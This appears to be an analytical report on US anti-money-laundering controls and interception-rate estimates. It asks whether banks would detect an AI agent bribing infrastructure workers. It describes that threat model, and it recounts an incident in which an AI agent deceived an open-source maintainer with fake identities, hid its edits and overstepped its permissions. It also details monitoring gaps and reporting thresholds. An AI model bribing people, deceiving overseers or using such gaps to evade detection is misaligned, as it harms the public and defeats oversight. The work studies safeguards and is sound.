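# Bank anti-money-laundering yield as a benchmark for detecting payments to corrupted infrastructure workers

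## How banks watch payments, and why this matters for infrastructure workers

Money laundering means disguising criminal money so that its owner can spend or invest it as though it came from honest work. Someone who sells drugs for cash or empties a stranger's savings account eventually needs a bank to accept an innocent story about where the money came from. Governments therefore require banks and other firms to identify their customers, watch transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. These legal duties are called anti-money-laundering (AML) controls.

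In the United States, these duties are based on a 1970 statute, now known as the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress expanded in 2001 and 2020. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, administers the act. FinCEN is also the country's financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives the reports and makes them available to investigators. Most countries have such a unit, and the Egmont Group, the network through which these units exchange information, has 182 members, according to FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025.

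### What a US bank has to do

The bank's duties begin when a customer opens an account. It must identify the customer and, if the customer is a company, everyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that verifying that a named owner is a real person does not establish that this person owns the company, and that the bank may take the customer's word on ownership unless it learns something that casts doubt on it. A bank can therefore hold accurate identity details for a company's stated owner and still not know who directs the company's payments. Changes that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 would not alter these ownership and control tests.

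After that, the bank has to keep watching. In transaction monitoring, software and staff compare account activity with rules or statistical models of what is normal. A mismatch raises an internal alert for a person to review. Reviewers close most alerts without reporting anything.

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed giving banks more freedom to concentrate on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN conceded in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction it handles. A bank would presumably not consider a technician with a steady salary and one current account higher risk, so such a rule would, if anything, move attention away from infrastructure workers.

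When a reviewer cannot explain an alert away, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities about activity it suspects. Some countries call it a suspicious transaction report. The US requirement appears in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file once a transaction, or several added together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

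- The money comes from illegal activity, or someone is moving it to hide its source, ownership or control. This is close to a legal description of laundering.
- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules themselves.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

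If a bribe paid into a technician's account led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), the most likely reason would be that the payment was unusual for that account. The bank can see the payment but not what the technician did in return, so detection depends heavily on how unusual the payment looks.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, counted from the day it first detects the facts that justify one, not from the day of the payment. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to look for one, up to a limit of 60 days in total. For matters that need immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. These deadlines suit an investigator building a case over months better than they suit a power company whose worker was paid for a single act of access the following week.

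Below $5,000, a bank may report but doesn't have to. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives the full thresholds as $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, with no minimum for insider abuse. That exemption covers only the bank's own insiders, so the bank applies the ordinary threshold to an engineer who sells access to a substation.

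Under a separate rule for cash, a bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious (eCFR, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*). The bank adds together one person's cash transactions on the same day and has 15 days to file (eCFR, *Filing of reports*). The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 dollars is about $72,880, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress.

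There is a local exception in certain ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico, where cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar firms must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). The order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It targets drug cartels and would affect an infrastructure worker only by accident.

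Bank transfers don't trigger a CTR, whatever their size. Banks do have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower that threshold to $250 for some cross-border payments. These records help someone who already has a reason to look, but they don't alert anyone to a transfer.

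Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September 2026 that his department was working on raising the SAR and CTR thresholds, and that it wanted to give banks credit for how long they have known a customer. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork for small banks, but it would also reduce scrutiny of the customers at issue here, who have long employment histories and long-held accounts, and whose conduct changes when they receive an offer.

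### Who receives the reports, and who can search them

Both kinds of report go to FinCEN, which received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal year 2025 from roughly 335,000 registered institutions and other filers. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.8 million of the SARs, and money services businesses filed 1.26 million. FinCEN's published breakdown by type of activity has lines for money laundering, fraud and structuring (splitting up cash to stay below a reporting threshold), but none for bribery, so it does not show how many SARs concern an employee who took money to misuse a job.

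Some 464 federal, state and local agencies, including police forces, regulators and national security bodies, can search FinCEN's database directly. They ran 2.52 million searches through FinCEN's own tool in the year, and federal partners that have the data built into their own systems ran another 61.38 million. However, GAO found that between 2014 and 2023 agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports (CTRs) filed in that period.

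A bank may not tell a worker's employer about a SAR. It may disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, only to FinCEN, law enforcement and the regulators who supervise it. Government officials may pass a SAR on only where their official duties require it, and the regulation expressly excludes answering requests for non-public information from those duties. A grid operator or data-centre company therefore cannot find out by asking whether any of its staff appear in the database. The employer could withdraw a worker's pass the same day, but it learns of a suspicion only if an investigator reads the report, recognises what it might mean and finds grounds to make contact.

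### An AI system that pays people

Banks' record of detecting illicit payments is relevant to AI safety because an AI agent might pay people to do physical tasks it cannot do itself. An AI agent is a model that has a goal and a set of tools and works through many steps with little supervision. Suppose such an agent comes to pursue aims its operators would reject. It can write, persuade and break into computers, but it needs a person to carry a device into a building, skip an inspection or open a locked room, and paying someone is an obvious way to get that help. The most useful person would be somebody who already has legitimate access to critical infrastructure, such as a power station or a data centre. A corrupted worker is a person with such access who takes money to misuse it.

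Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the idea its fullest legal treatment. He argues that AI agents can already commit physical crimes by hiring people through ordinary labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. Once a user has handed over card details or a login, the agent can find a worker, send instructions and pay. The worker provides the hands, car and senses that the agent lacks. Krook bases his argument on constructed scenarios rather than observed crimes, and he leaves attacks on critical infrastructure to future research. The people hired in his scenarios may not know that their errand is part of a crime, whereas an engineer who takes money to leave a door unlocked will usually know that something is wrong. This difference matters for detection because it gives the engineer a reason to hide the payment.

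Some evidence suggests that software now recruits people, though for more modest work. RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for humans and pay them. The Decoder, in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, suspected that the site was largely a joke. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7 percent) had arrived through channels meant for software rather than through the website, though the researchers caution that a human could have been behind any of them. They also sorted the suspect posts into six kinds of abuse, including account fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance, but not buying access to infrastructure.

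Excluding two joke posts, the prices ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, so a single payment at any of these rates would fall well short of the $5,000 at which a US bank must consider filing a SAR. Bribing an engineer would presumably cost more than hiring someone for an errand, but Mehta and Deshkumar's data cannot show how much more. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including every post that had come through a software channel, so a worker may not know that an AI system is paying and would then be unable to inform the bank.

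The closest real case to the scenario comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes events of late July 2026 involving a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which the institute had set for agents built on seven models over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

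In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then invented several identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI noticed only because its security team saw traffic leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

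A maintainer's right to approve code is a kind of privileged access, and here an agent tried to get a person to misuse it, without any instruction to deceive. That part of the scenario has now happened, but the agent's method was deception, and AISI's account mentions no offer of money. AISI also cautions that its test conditions were deliberately permissive, that some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, and that it cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. There is little independent confirmation. Scientific American covered the incident, but AISI declined its requests for an interview. AISI plans an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but that review was still being scoped when AISI published.

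A news search found no documented case of an AI system bribing an infrastructure worker, though this doesn't show that none has occurred. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, an overview from autumn 2026, describes agents that broke into government websites and deceived people, but none that paid a worker. The closest financial episode is in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, where an agent spent cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. The coins were test tokens with no monetary value, and the agent used them to finish a programming task. The threat is therefore a forecast, based on the facts that some agents have deceived people, some agents can reach a labour market, and people sometimes take bribes.

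One possible safeguard is to monitor the finances of workers who have access to the infrastructure. Anyone paid to misuse that access usually has a bank account, and banks already monitor payments on a scale that no infrastructure company could match. The bank only has to notice money that the worker's salary doesn't explain, without understanding the AI system or its goals. But although these banks file millions of reports a year, the anti-money-laundering system they belong to seizes only around one percent of criminal money, or less, by most estimates. Does that seizure rate tell us how often a payment to a corrupted worker would be caught?

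## Estimates of the share of criminal money that is intercepted

Researchers calculate the interception rate by dividing the money that authorities seize, freeze or confiscate by the estimated criminal money that exists over the same period. This rate is much less certain than a single percentage suggests. Police and court records of the money intercepted are patchy, and the total is always an estimate because criminals do not declare what they earn. The rate also counts dollars, not payments, so it does not directly show what share of payments is detected.

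Three estimates are often cited. The best known comes from a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011). It concluded that authorities worldwide seize and freeze much less than 1 percent of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2 percent. *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), a survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, gives a confiscation rate of 1.1 percent. Ronald Pol, a persistent critic of AML policy, estimated 0.1 percent or less in *Anti-money laundering* (2020).

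| Estimate | Money intercepted | Criminal money | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion available for laundering worldwide | Seizures from 2010 or the latest year available, criminal money from 2009 | 0.2% |
| Europol, frozen assets | €2.4 billion a year | €110 billion a year from illicit markets in the EU | Seizures from 2010–2014, criminal money from 2010 | 2.2% |
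| Europol, confiscated assets | €1.2 billion a year | The same €110 billion | The same | 1.1% |
| Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* | About $3 billion a year | About $3 trillion a year worldwide | Published in 2020 | 0.1% |

Freezing or seizing property holds it temporarily while a case proceeds, whereas confiscation takes it permanently after a final court decision. Europol's two rates differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

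### What authorities count as seized

Pietschmann and Walker's $3.1 billion, taken from data collected by the US State Department, covers seizures connected with money laundering in 38 of the 62 countries analysed. More than 80 percent of the money came from North America, which leaves less than $620 million for the other countries. The $1.6 trillion covers the whole world, including countries whose seizures are missing from the $3.1 billion, and this pushes the rate down.

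Pietschmann and Walker put criminal income in the United States at about $300 billion for 2010. If North American seizures came to roughly $2.5 billion, the interception rate there was about 0.8 percent, four times the worldwide figure of 0.2 percent. The comparison is rough because North America includes more than the United States, but it suggests that the worldwide figure is low in large part because data are missing from other regions.

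Europol had a different problem. It sent its survey to the asset recovery offices of the EU's 28 member states, the national units that trace criminal property. Offices in 25 states replied, but only 21 offices gave figures for frozen assets and only 15 for confiscated ones. To get from these replies to a total for the EU, Europol went through three steps:

1. It averaged the yearly values across offices, leaving out the highest and the lowest. This gave €96.3 million a year in frozen assets per country and €38.8 million in confiscated assets.
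2. It compared these averages with the average GDP of the countries that had replied. Frozen assets came to 0.018 percent of GDP and confiscated assets to 0.009 percent.
3. It assumed that the same percentages held for the whole EU and multiplied them by the EU's GDP, which produced €2.4 billion and €1.2 billion.

Excluding the highest value makes a large difference, because in every year of the survey the largest figure from a single office exceeded Europol's estimate for the entire EU. These single-office figures ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion for frozen assets and from €1.5 billion to €4.0 billion for confiscated assets. Europol notes that some offices reported everything they held at the time, not what they had taken that year. This plausibly explains the outliers, and if it does, Europol was right to exclude them. But if the €4.0 billion was a true annual figure, that office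 alone confiscated the equivalent of 3.6 percent of the EU's estimated criminal money.

The figures are also hard to interpret because confiscation usually comes three to six years after the freezing order, so the confiscations of 2014 relate to crimes from well before then. In some countries, the authorities return a significant amount of seized property to victims before any final decision, and the confiscation statistics never include it. Europol's data do not fully support its headline finding that 98.9 percent of criminal profits remain at the disposal of criminals, because some of that money has gone back to victims and criminals have presumably spent much of the rest.

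A more recent figure casts doubt on Pol's $3 billion. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, which found that the United States recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets between 2021 and 2025. That is $3.6 billion a year from one country, more than Pol's total for the world. Adding Europol's €1.2 billion gives nearly $5 billion, or about 0.16 percent of Pol's $3 trillion. The years do not match and most countries are missing, so the true worldwide rate is probably higher than Pol's. However, authorities would have to intercept $30 billion a year to reach 1 percent of $3 trillion.

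### How researchers estimate criminal money

Pietschmann and Walker based their worldwide figure on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Their best estimate for all criminal proceeds in 2009 was $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 percent of world GDP. They estimated that $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 percent of GDP, was available for laundering through the financial system. The rest never reaches that stage, often because criminals spend it. For example, they calculated that 92 percent of wholesale cocaine profits were available for laundering, compared with only 46 percent of retail profits, because small dealers live on what they earn.

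The $1.6 trillion estimate has a range of 2.1 to 4.0 percent of GDP. With $3.1 billion in seizures, the interception rate is 0.25 percent at the low end of that range and 0.13 percent at the high end. The rate depends even more on which crimes are counted. Counting only drug trafficking and other transnational organised crime reduces the money available for laundering to $580 billion and raises the rate to 0.5 percent. Including tax and customs offences would lower the rate.

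Many publications instead cite a simpler figure, that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world GDP each year. Pietschmann and Walker traced its history, and there is very little evidence behind it. The lower end matches a calculation that FATF made soon after the G7 countries founded it in 1989. FATF started with drug sales in the United States and Europe, which it put at $124 billion a year, and assumed that $85 billion of this was available for laundering. It also assumed that drugs made up a quarter of all illegal income. Four times $85 billion is $340 billion, or 2 percent of world GDP at the time.

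Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave the full range in a speech to FATF on 10 February 1998. He said that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that 2 to 5 percent "would probably be a consensus range". No published method supports the range, although the World Bank traces it to a 1996 IMF working paper by the economist Vito Tanzi. From 1996 to 2000, FATF worked with the main national and international experts to produce a more scientific estimate, but failed for lack of data. Peter Reuter, an economist who worked on that attempt, later concluded that the available methods give no more than "an indicative order of magnitude".

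Later publications mostly dropped these caveats. UN News' *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009* describes the UNODC result as in line with a range that the IMF had "previously established", which is more than Camdessus claimed. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because Pietschmann and Walker built the UNODC figure from existing estimates. *The Money Laundering Surge Crypto Enforcement Gaps*, from the consultancy Kroll, gives the range as $800 billion to $2 trillion, "equivalent to 2%–5% of global GDP". Those dollar amounts are 2%–5% of a $40 trillion world economy, but the world economy was already $58 trillion in 2009.

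Interception rates have also been copied from source to source, and repeated reports of "about one percent" often come from one calculation. The Royal Gazette, a newspaper in Bermuda, credits Interpol and UNODC with the estimate that authorities confiscate less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds. Pietschmann and Walker's figure, however, was for money seized and frozen, as a share of laundered money only. *Commission Assesses EU’s Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the European Commission was still using Europol's percentages and the €110 billion estimate of criminal money in June 2020, when that estimate was ten years old.

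Estimates of total criminal proceeds, the denominator of the interception rate, can change substantially even within one country. John Walker, co-author of the UNODC report, estimated that crime in Australia generated the equivalent of 2.8 percent of GDP in 1998. Five years later, the same method with new data gave 1.5 percent, mainly because the estimate for fraud had fallen sharply. If the Australian police had confiscated the same share of GDP in both years, the lower estimate alone would have nearly doubled their interception rate.

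In Germany, an estimate for 2007 and 2008 started with known proceeds, including those from recorded crime, which came to €18.1 billion without tax evasion. Multiplying several categories by 2.5 to allow for unreported crime raised the total to €32.1 billion. Victim surveys offered some support for an adjustment, but the ratio of victims to recorded crimes varied from 2.6 for car theft to 11 for consumer fraud. Including tax evasion brought the total to €57.1 billion. For the same amount seized, Germany's estimated interception rate could therefore differ by a factor of about three, depending on which total is used.

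Europol's narrower estimate of criminal income also explains most of the gap between its interception rates and UNODC's. Europol took its €110 billion from research by Savona and Riccardi of the Transcrime institute, who estimated that illicit markets in the EU generated 0.9 percent of GDP. UNODC's figure for all criminal proceeds is 3.6 percent of world GDP, four times as large a share. If criminal proceeds in the EU also came to 3.6 percent of GDP, confiscations worth 0.009 percent of GDP would amount to an interception rate of 0.25 percent, close to the UNODC figure. Europol attributes its higher rates to comparing seizures with all illicit proceeds and not just the laundered part, but this would make its rates lower, because all proceeds must be at least as large as the laundered part.

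### A current ratio for the United States

The $18 billion recovered in the United States over 2021–2025 averages $3.6 billion a year. Calculating a more recent interception rate from this figure is again difficult without a usable estimate of criminal proceeds. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) puts the proceeds of fraud and drug trafficking at "hundreds of billions of dollars" a year, which is too vague for a calculation.

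Pietschmann and Walker tentatively estimate that US criminal income was $300 billion in 2010, or 2 percent of GDP, a figure that is old but usable. It is a rounded middle value between two projections from Reuter's estimate that criminal income, excluding tax evasion, was 2.3 percent of GDP in 2000. The 2010 total would have been about $350 billion if that share had held, and about $235 billion if criminal income had kept growing by the same dollar amounts as in the 1990s. Kroll attributes a similar figure to the Treasury, up to $300 billion laundered through the US financial system each year.

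The Treasury's assessment also cites two estimates for fraud alone. GAO estimated that the federal government loses $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated total fraud losses in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion, of which victims reported about $12.7 billion.

| What the $3.6 billion is divided by | Amount a year | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses in 2024, the FTC's upper estimate | $195.9 billion | 1.8% |
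| Criminal income in 2010, low estimate by Pietschmann and Walker | $235 billion | 1.5% |
| Criminal income in 2010, middle estimate | $300 billion | 1.2% |
| Criminal income in 2010, high estimate | $350 billion | 1.0% |
| Fraud against the federal government, GAO's range | $233–521 billion | 1.5–0.7% |
| Criminal income today, if still 2% of an economy about twice as large as in 2010 | About $600 billion | 0.6% |
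| All illicit income in 2000, including tax evasion | $779 billion | 0.5% |

The rate varies by a factor of nearly four, and none of the denominators is quite right. The fraud estimates leave out drugs and all other crime, so the rates based on them are too high. The 2010 totals also make the rate too high, because they are compared with recoveries from the 2020s. The row that scales criminal income to the present economy best matches the period of the recoveries, but it assumes that criminal income has grown exactly as fast as GDP.

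The amount recovered is also uncertain. ABC Color reports that the United States returned about $5 billion to victims over the same five years. If this is in addition to the $18 billion, recoveries rise to $4.6 billion a year, and a rate of 1.2 percent becomes 1.5 percent. US authorities probably recover around 1 percent of criminal income, give or take a factor of two. This is several times the worldwide estimates, and the United States accounts for a large part of the world's seizures.

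### Whether a low rate means that the controls fail

Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes a passage from Pol's paper that compares the $3 billion authorities intercept with the more than $300 billion that banks and other businesses spend on compliance, plus $8 billion a year in penalties. Businesses spend over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol suggests it is reasonable to ask whether the laws' real target is legitimate business.

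This comparison sets the cost of the whole AML system against only one of its results. The controls also exist to help convict offenders and to make crime less attractive, and recovered money measures neither. Judging whether the $300 billion is well spent would require knowing how much crime the controls prevent. If each dollar of criminal income did a dollar of harm, then on Pol's figures the controls would cover their cost by preventing $300 billion of that income, a tenth of his $3 trillion total. Pietschmann and Walker found that the social costs of illicit drug use were about twice what organised crime earned from drugs. At that ratio, preventing about a twentieth of criminal income would be enough. Nobody has shown that the controls prevent this much, but the interception rate cannot be used to rule it out.

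Academics who study the system have long complained that such evidence is missing. FATF grades countries on how effective their controls are, but Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), quoted in Pol's *Anti-money laundering*, found that these evaluations bear little resemblance to evaluation in the social sciences, which measures how well a policy achieves its goals. Pol agrees, arguing in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that FATF labels outputs and activities as "outcomes". A country can earn a good grade for filing reports and inspecting banks without evidence that this reduced crime.

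Pol goes further by offering a number. *Uncomfortable truths* (2018) uses the share of criminal funds that authorities seize as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Missing data could undermine this proxy as much as they undermine FATF's grades. Pol partly concedes this, since the abstract of *Anti-money laundering* describes the data as "poorly validated", but he essentially argues that the rates are too low for the errors to matter. In *Ron Pol details his research*, an article for general readers, he writes that the controls barely amount to a rounding error in criminals' accounts.

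Pol is probably right about how much money criminals lose. The corrections above change the rates by factors of two to five, but a rate of 0.2 percent would have to be wrong by a factor of fifty to reach 10 percent. His conclusion about whether AML controls work does not follow, because the interception rate omits much of what the controls do and counts much money that was intercepted by other means.

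Europol's figure of 1.1 percent overstates the share of criminal money intercepted because of banks. Europol asked recovery offices for the value of what they had frozen and confiscated, including houses and other property, but not what had started each investigation. Its survey therefore does not show how much of the 1.1 percent began with a suspicious activity report. If police stop a car and find $200,000 in drug money, the seizure may enter the national statistics even though no bank noticed anything.

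In other respects the rate understates what the controls achieve. A bank's report may lead investigators to a fraudster who has already spent everything, so the bank has done its job but nothing is seized. A bank may also close an account or refuse a transfer, which makes crime harder without taking any money from the criminal. The rate also leaves out deterrence. If the controls discouraged half of all profitable crime and authorities kept seizing the same share of what remained, the interception rate would not change. An engineer who turned down a bribe for fear of the bank's questions would not appear in the statistics either, even though the safeguard would have worked for the power company.

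Pietschmann and Walker's comparison of drug and money seizures seems to support Pol. Authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, but only 0.2 percent of laundered money. They wondered whether launderers were really so much smarter than traffickers, and concluded that countries were more likely failing to apply laws they already had. But criminal money is also harder to recognize than drugs. Cocaine is illegal wherever an officer finds it, whereas someone has to prove that a dollar came from a drug sale. Europol names this difficulty as one possible reason why only about half of frozen assets are eventually confiscated. Bribes are hard to recognize for the same reason, since they can sit in a bank account next to a salary without looking illegal.

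### Why a share of money is not a share of payments

Even a perfectly measured interception rate would not give the detection probability, the chance that a given corrupt payment leads someone to act on it. The rate gives every dollar equal weight, so a few large cases can dominate it. For a power company, the share of payments detected matters more than the share of dollars, because a $10,000 bribe to an engineer may do as much damage as a $10 million bribe to somebody else.

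Take 1,000 criminal payments, of which 999 are for $10,000 and one is for $10 million. Together they come to $19.99 million.

| What the authorities catch | Share of the money | Share of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $10 million payment | 50% | 0.1% |
| Ten of the $10,000 payments | 0.5% | 1% |

Measured by the share of criminal money intercepted, authorities who catch the one large payment do a hundred times better than those who catch ten small ones. But if one of the small payments goes to a substation technician, only the authorities who catch small payments could find it, and their chance of doing so is about 1 in 100.

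The relation between the two shares can be written exactly:

share of money caught = share of payments caught + (covariance of capture and size ÷ average payment size)

The covariance measures how closely a payment's chance of being caught is tied to its size. If large and small payments are equally likely to be caught, the covariance is zero and the share of money caught equals the share of payments caught. If authorities are more likely to catch large payments, it is positive and the share of money overstates the share of payments; if they are more likely to catch small ones, it is negative and the share of money understates the share of payments. In the case of the single $10 million payment, the covariance term accounts for almost all of the 50 percent.

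An interception rate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with almost any detection probability. If the 999 small payments in the example were for $100 each, authorities who caught all of them but missed the $10 million payment would have intercepted about 1 percent of the money and 99.9 percent of the payments. Converting one share into the other requires knowing how many payments there were, how large they were and which ones the authorities caught. UNODC, Europol and Pol estimated none of these.

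Some evidence suggests that the covariance is positive in practice. According to the US Treasury, the median loss in money-laundering cases that ended in a sentence rose from $208,000 to $526,000 over five years. In 2024, 32 percent of these cases involved losses above $1.5 million, up from 17 percent in 2019. These cases thus involve far more than the $5,000 at which a US bank must consider filing a report, or the $25 that an AI agent might offer for an errand. If seizures follow the same pattern, a small payment is less likely to be caught than the interception rate implies.

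This evidence has limits. A loss of $526,000 may be the sum of many small payments, any one of which could have exposed the scheme. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and they may pass over small ones that a bank has reported. In those cases the bank detected the payment but no prosecution followed, which is a different weakness from the bank failing to notice it.

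## Where cases are lost between a payment and an investigation

The share of criminal money that authorities seize does not give the chance of catching one payment, so it is more useful to follow a payment through the system. Suppose someone pays $8,000 into a substation technician's ordinary US bank account to have a gate left unlocked. The sum is above the $5,000 threshold for a suspicious activity report (SAR). For the system to catch the payment, the bank's software has to examine it and raise an alert, a reviewer has to file a SAR, and a government official has to open the SAR and act on it. The available figures for these stages come from different countries and years, and none is specific to bribes.

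### Payments that the software never examines

The clearest evidence comes from TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice as part of a criminal settlement in October 2024, the bank admitted that its automated system had failed to monitor 92 percent of transactions by number, and 74 percent by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions numbered 14.6 billion and were worth $18.3 trillion.

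From about 2011 the bank excluded transfers between its own accounts, most cheques and all domestic Automated Clearing House (ACH) payments from its monitoring. ACH is a network that moves money between US banks. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the parallel civil settlement, it carries wages, bills and some payments from apps such as Venmo.

The two percentages imply that the unmonitored transactions averaged about $1,250 and the monitored ones about $5,100. Smaller payments were therefore less likely to be monitored, so the monitored share of money overstates the monitored share of payments.

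TD Bank's unmonitored transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk, and most were presumably wages, rent and shopping, so the 92 percent figure does not measure the share of crime that the bank missed. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank wilfully failed to report at about $1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of one percent of the unmonitored value. But that total covers only what investigators identified afterwards, and they are unlikely to have looked for a payment of $8,000 to a technician.

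What would have happened to the $8,000 depends on how it arrived:

| How the $8,000 reaches the technician's account | Automated monitoring at TD Bank |
|---|---|
| ACH transfer from another US bank | None from about 2011 |
| Transfer from another TD Bank account | None from about 2011 |
| Cheque | Usually none |
| Zelle, an app for payments between individuals | None until 2020, then two rules that required more than $10,000 in deposits within five days |
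| Wire transfer | At least the same two rules, which $8,000 would not trigger |

The two rules were almost useless for Zelle. They flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but a personal customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days. Only someone who used nearly the whole monthly allowance within five days could have triggered an alert. TD Bank customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle over the period.

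TD Bank also had no rules for detecting changes in a customer's own behaviour, although the Justice Department calls such changes a standard indicator of suspicious activity. This gap matters more for the technician, because $8,000 stands out only in an account that otherwise receives the same salary every month. A bank that never compares customers with their own past activity has little chance of noticing it.

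TD Bank is an extreme case. FinCEN found that it knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on its controls than its peers, though the bank has admitted only the facts in its criminal plea. Other banks presumably monitor much more, but they do not normally publish what they monitor, and even their supervisors can get the wrong impression. In July 2021, TD Bank executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, that the bank was monitoring Zelle, but they were referring to the two rules above. A power company has far less access to a bank than the OCC does, so it cannot tell whether anyone is monitoring its workers' accounts.

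Bank staff can also refer anything odd to the compliance department, which gives a payment a second chance of detection. This works best for customers who bring bags of cash to the counter, because an electronic transfer never passes a cashier. Staff can also be bribed. In its criminal charges against TD Bank, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) describes how a launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through the bank while giving its employees over $57,000 in gift cards. He was paying insiders to misuse their access, and gift cards need not appear in a bank account.

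### From an alert to a report

After the software examines a payment, it still has to raise an alert. There is no good public figure for how often it does so for illicit payments, because a bank that misses one usually never learns that it was illicit.

More is known about what happens after an alert. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 of its member banks about their work in 2017 for its report *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from a single alert, reviewers closed 96 percent of alerts without reporting anything. The true share is lower if many SARs combined several alerts about the same customer, and higher if many began with a tip from staff or a question from the police.

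Most unusual payments have an honest explanation, so closing so many alerts is not necessarily a mistake. A reviewer of the technician's account sees an $8,000 payment and perhaps the sender's name, and may reasonably conclude that the technician has sold a motorcycle. The survey cannot show how many of the roughly 15 million closed alerts concerned real crimes, which is the number that matters most for judging the reviewers.

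Reviewers also run out of time. In 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts, and its staff handled fewer than 60 percent of alerts within the bank's own time limits. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the bank's global head of AML responded in part with a plan to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor", according to FinCEN. That year a consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. TD Bank was monitoring only 8 percent of its transactions, so monitoring all of them with the same rules and staff would have made the backlog much worse.

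Banks in some countries also seem to report payments on weaker suspicion than banks in others. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Varies Significantly Across Europe*, from ACAMS, an association of AML specialists, compares how many reports national authorities received in 2017 per €1 billion of bank assets. The figure was 47 in the United Kingdom, 37 in Luxembourg and 1.7 in Switzerland. Bank assets are a poor guide to the number of payments, especially where banks manage large fortunes, but laundering is unlikely to differ by a factor of 28 between the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Some of the gap must come from what banks choose to report, so the same $8,000 could lead to a report in one country but not in another.

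### From a report to an investigation

If the bank does file a SAR on the technician, it is one of millions filed that year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. A calendar-year count of about 4.1 million also circulates, roughly 700,000 below the 2025 total. The three-month offset between US fiscal and calendar years cannot explain a gap that large when the totals change so little from year to year. The lower count must refer to an earlier year or leave out some filings.

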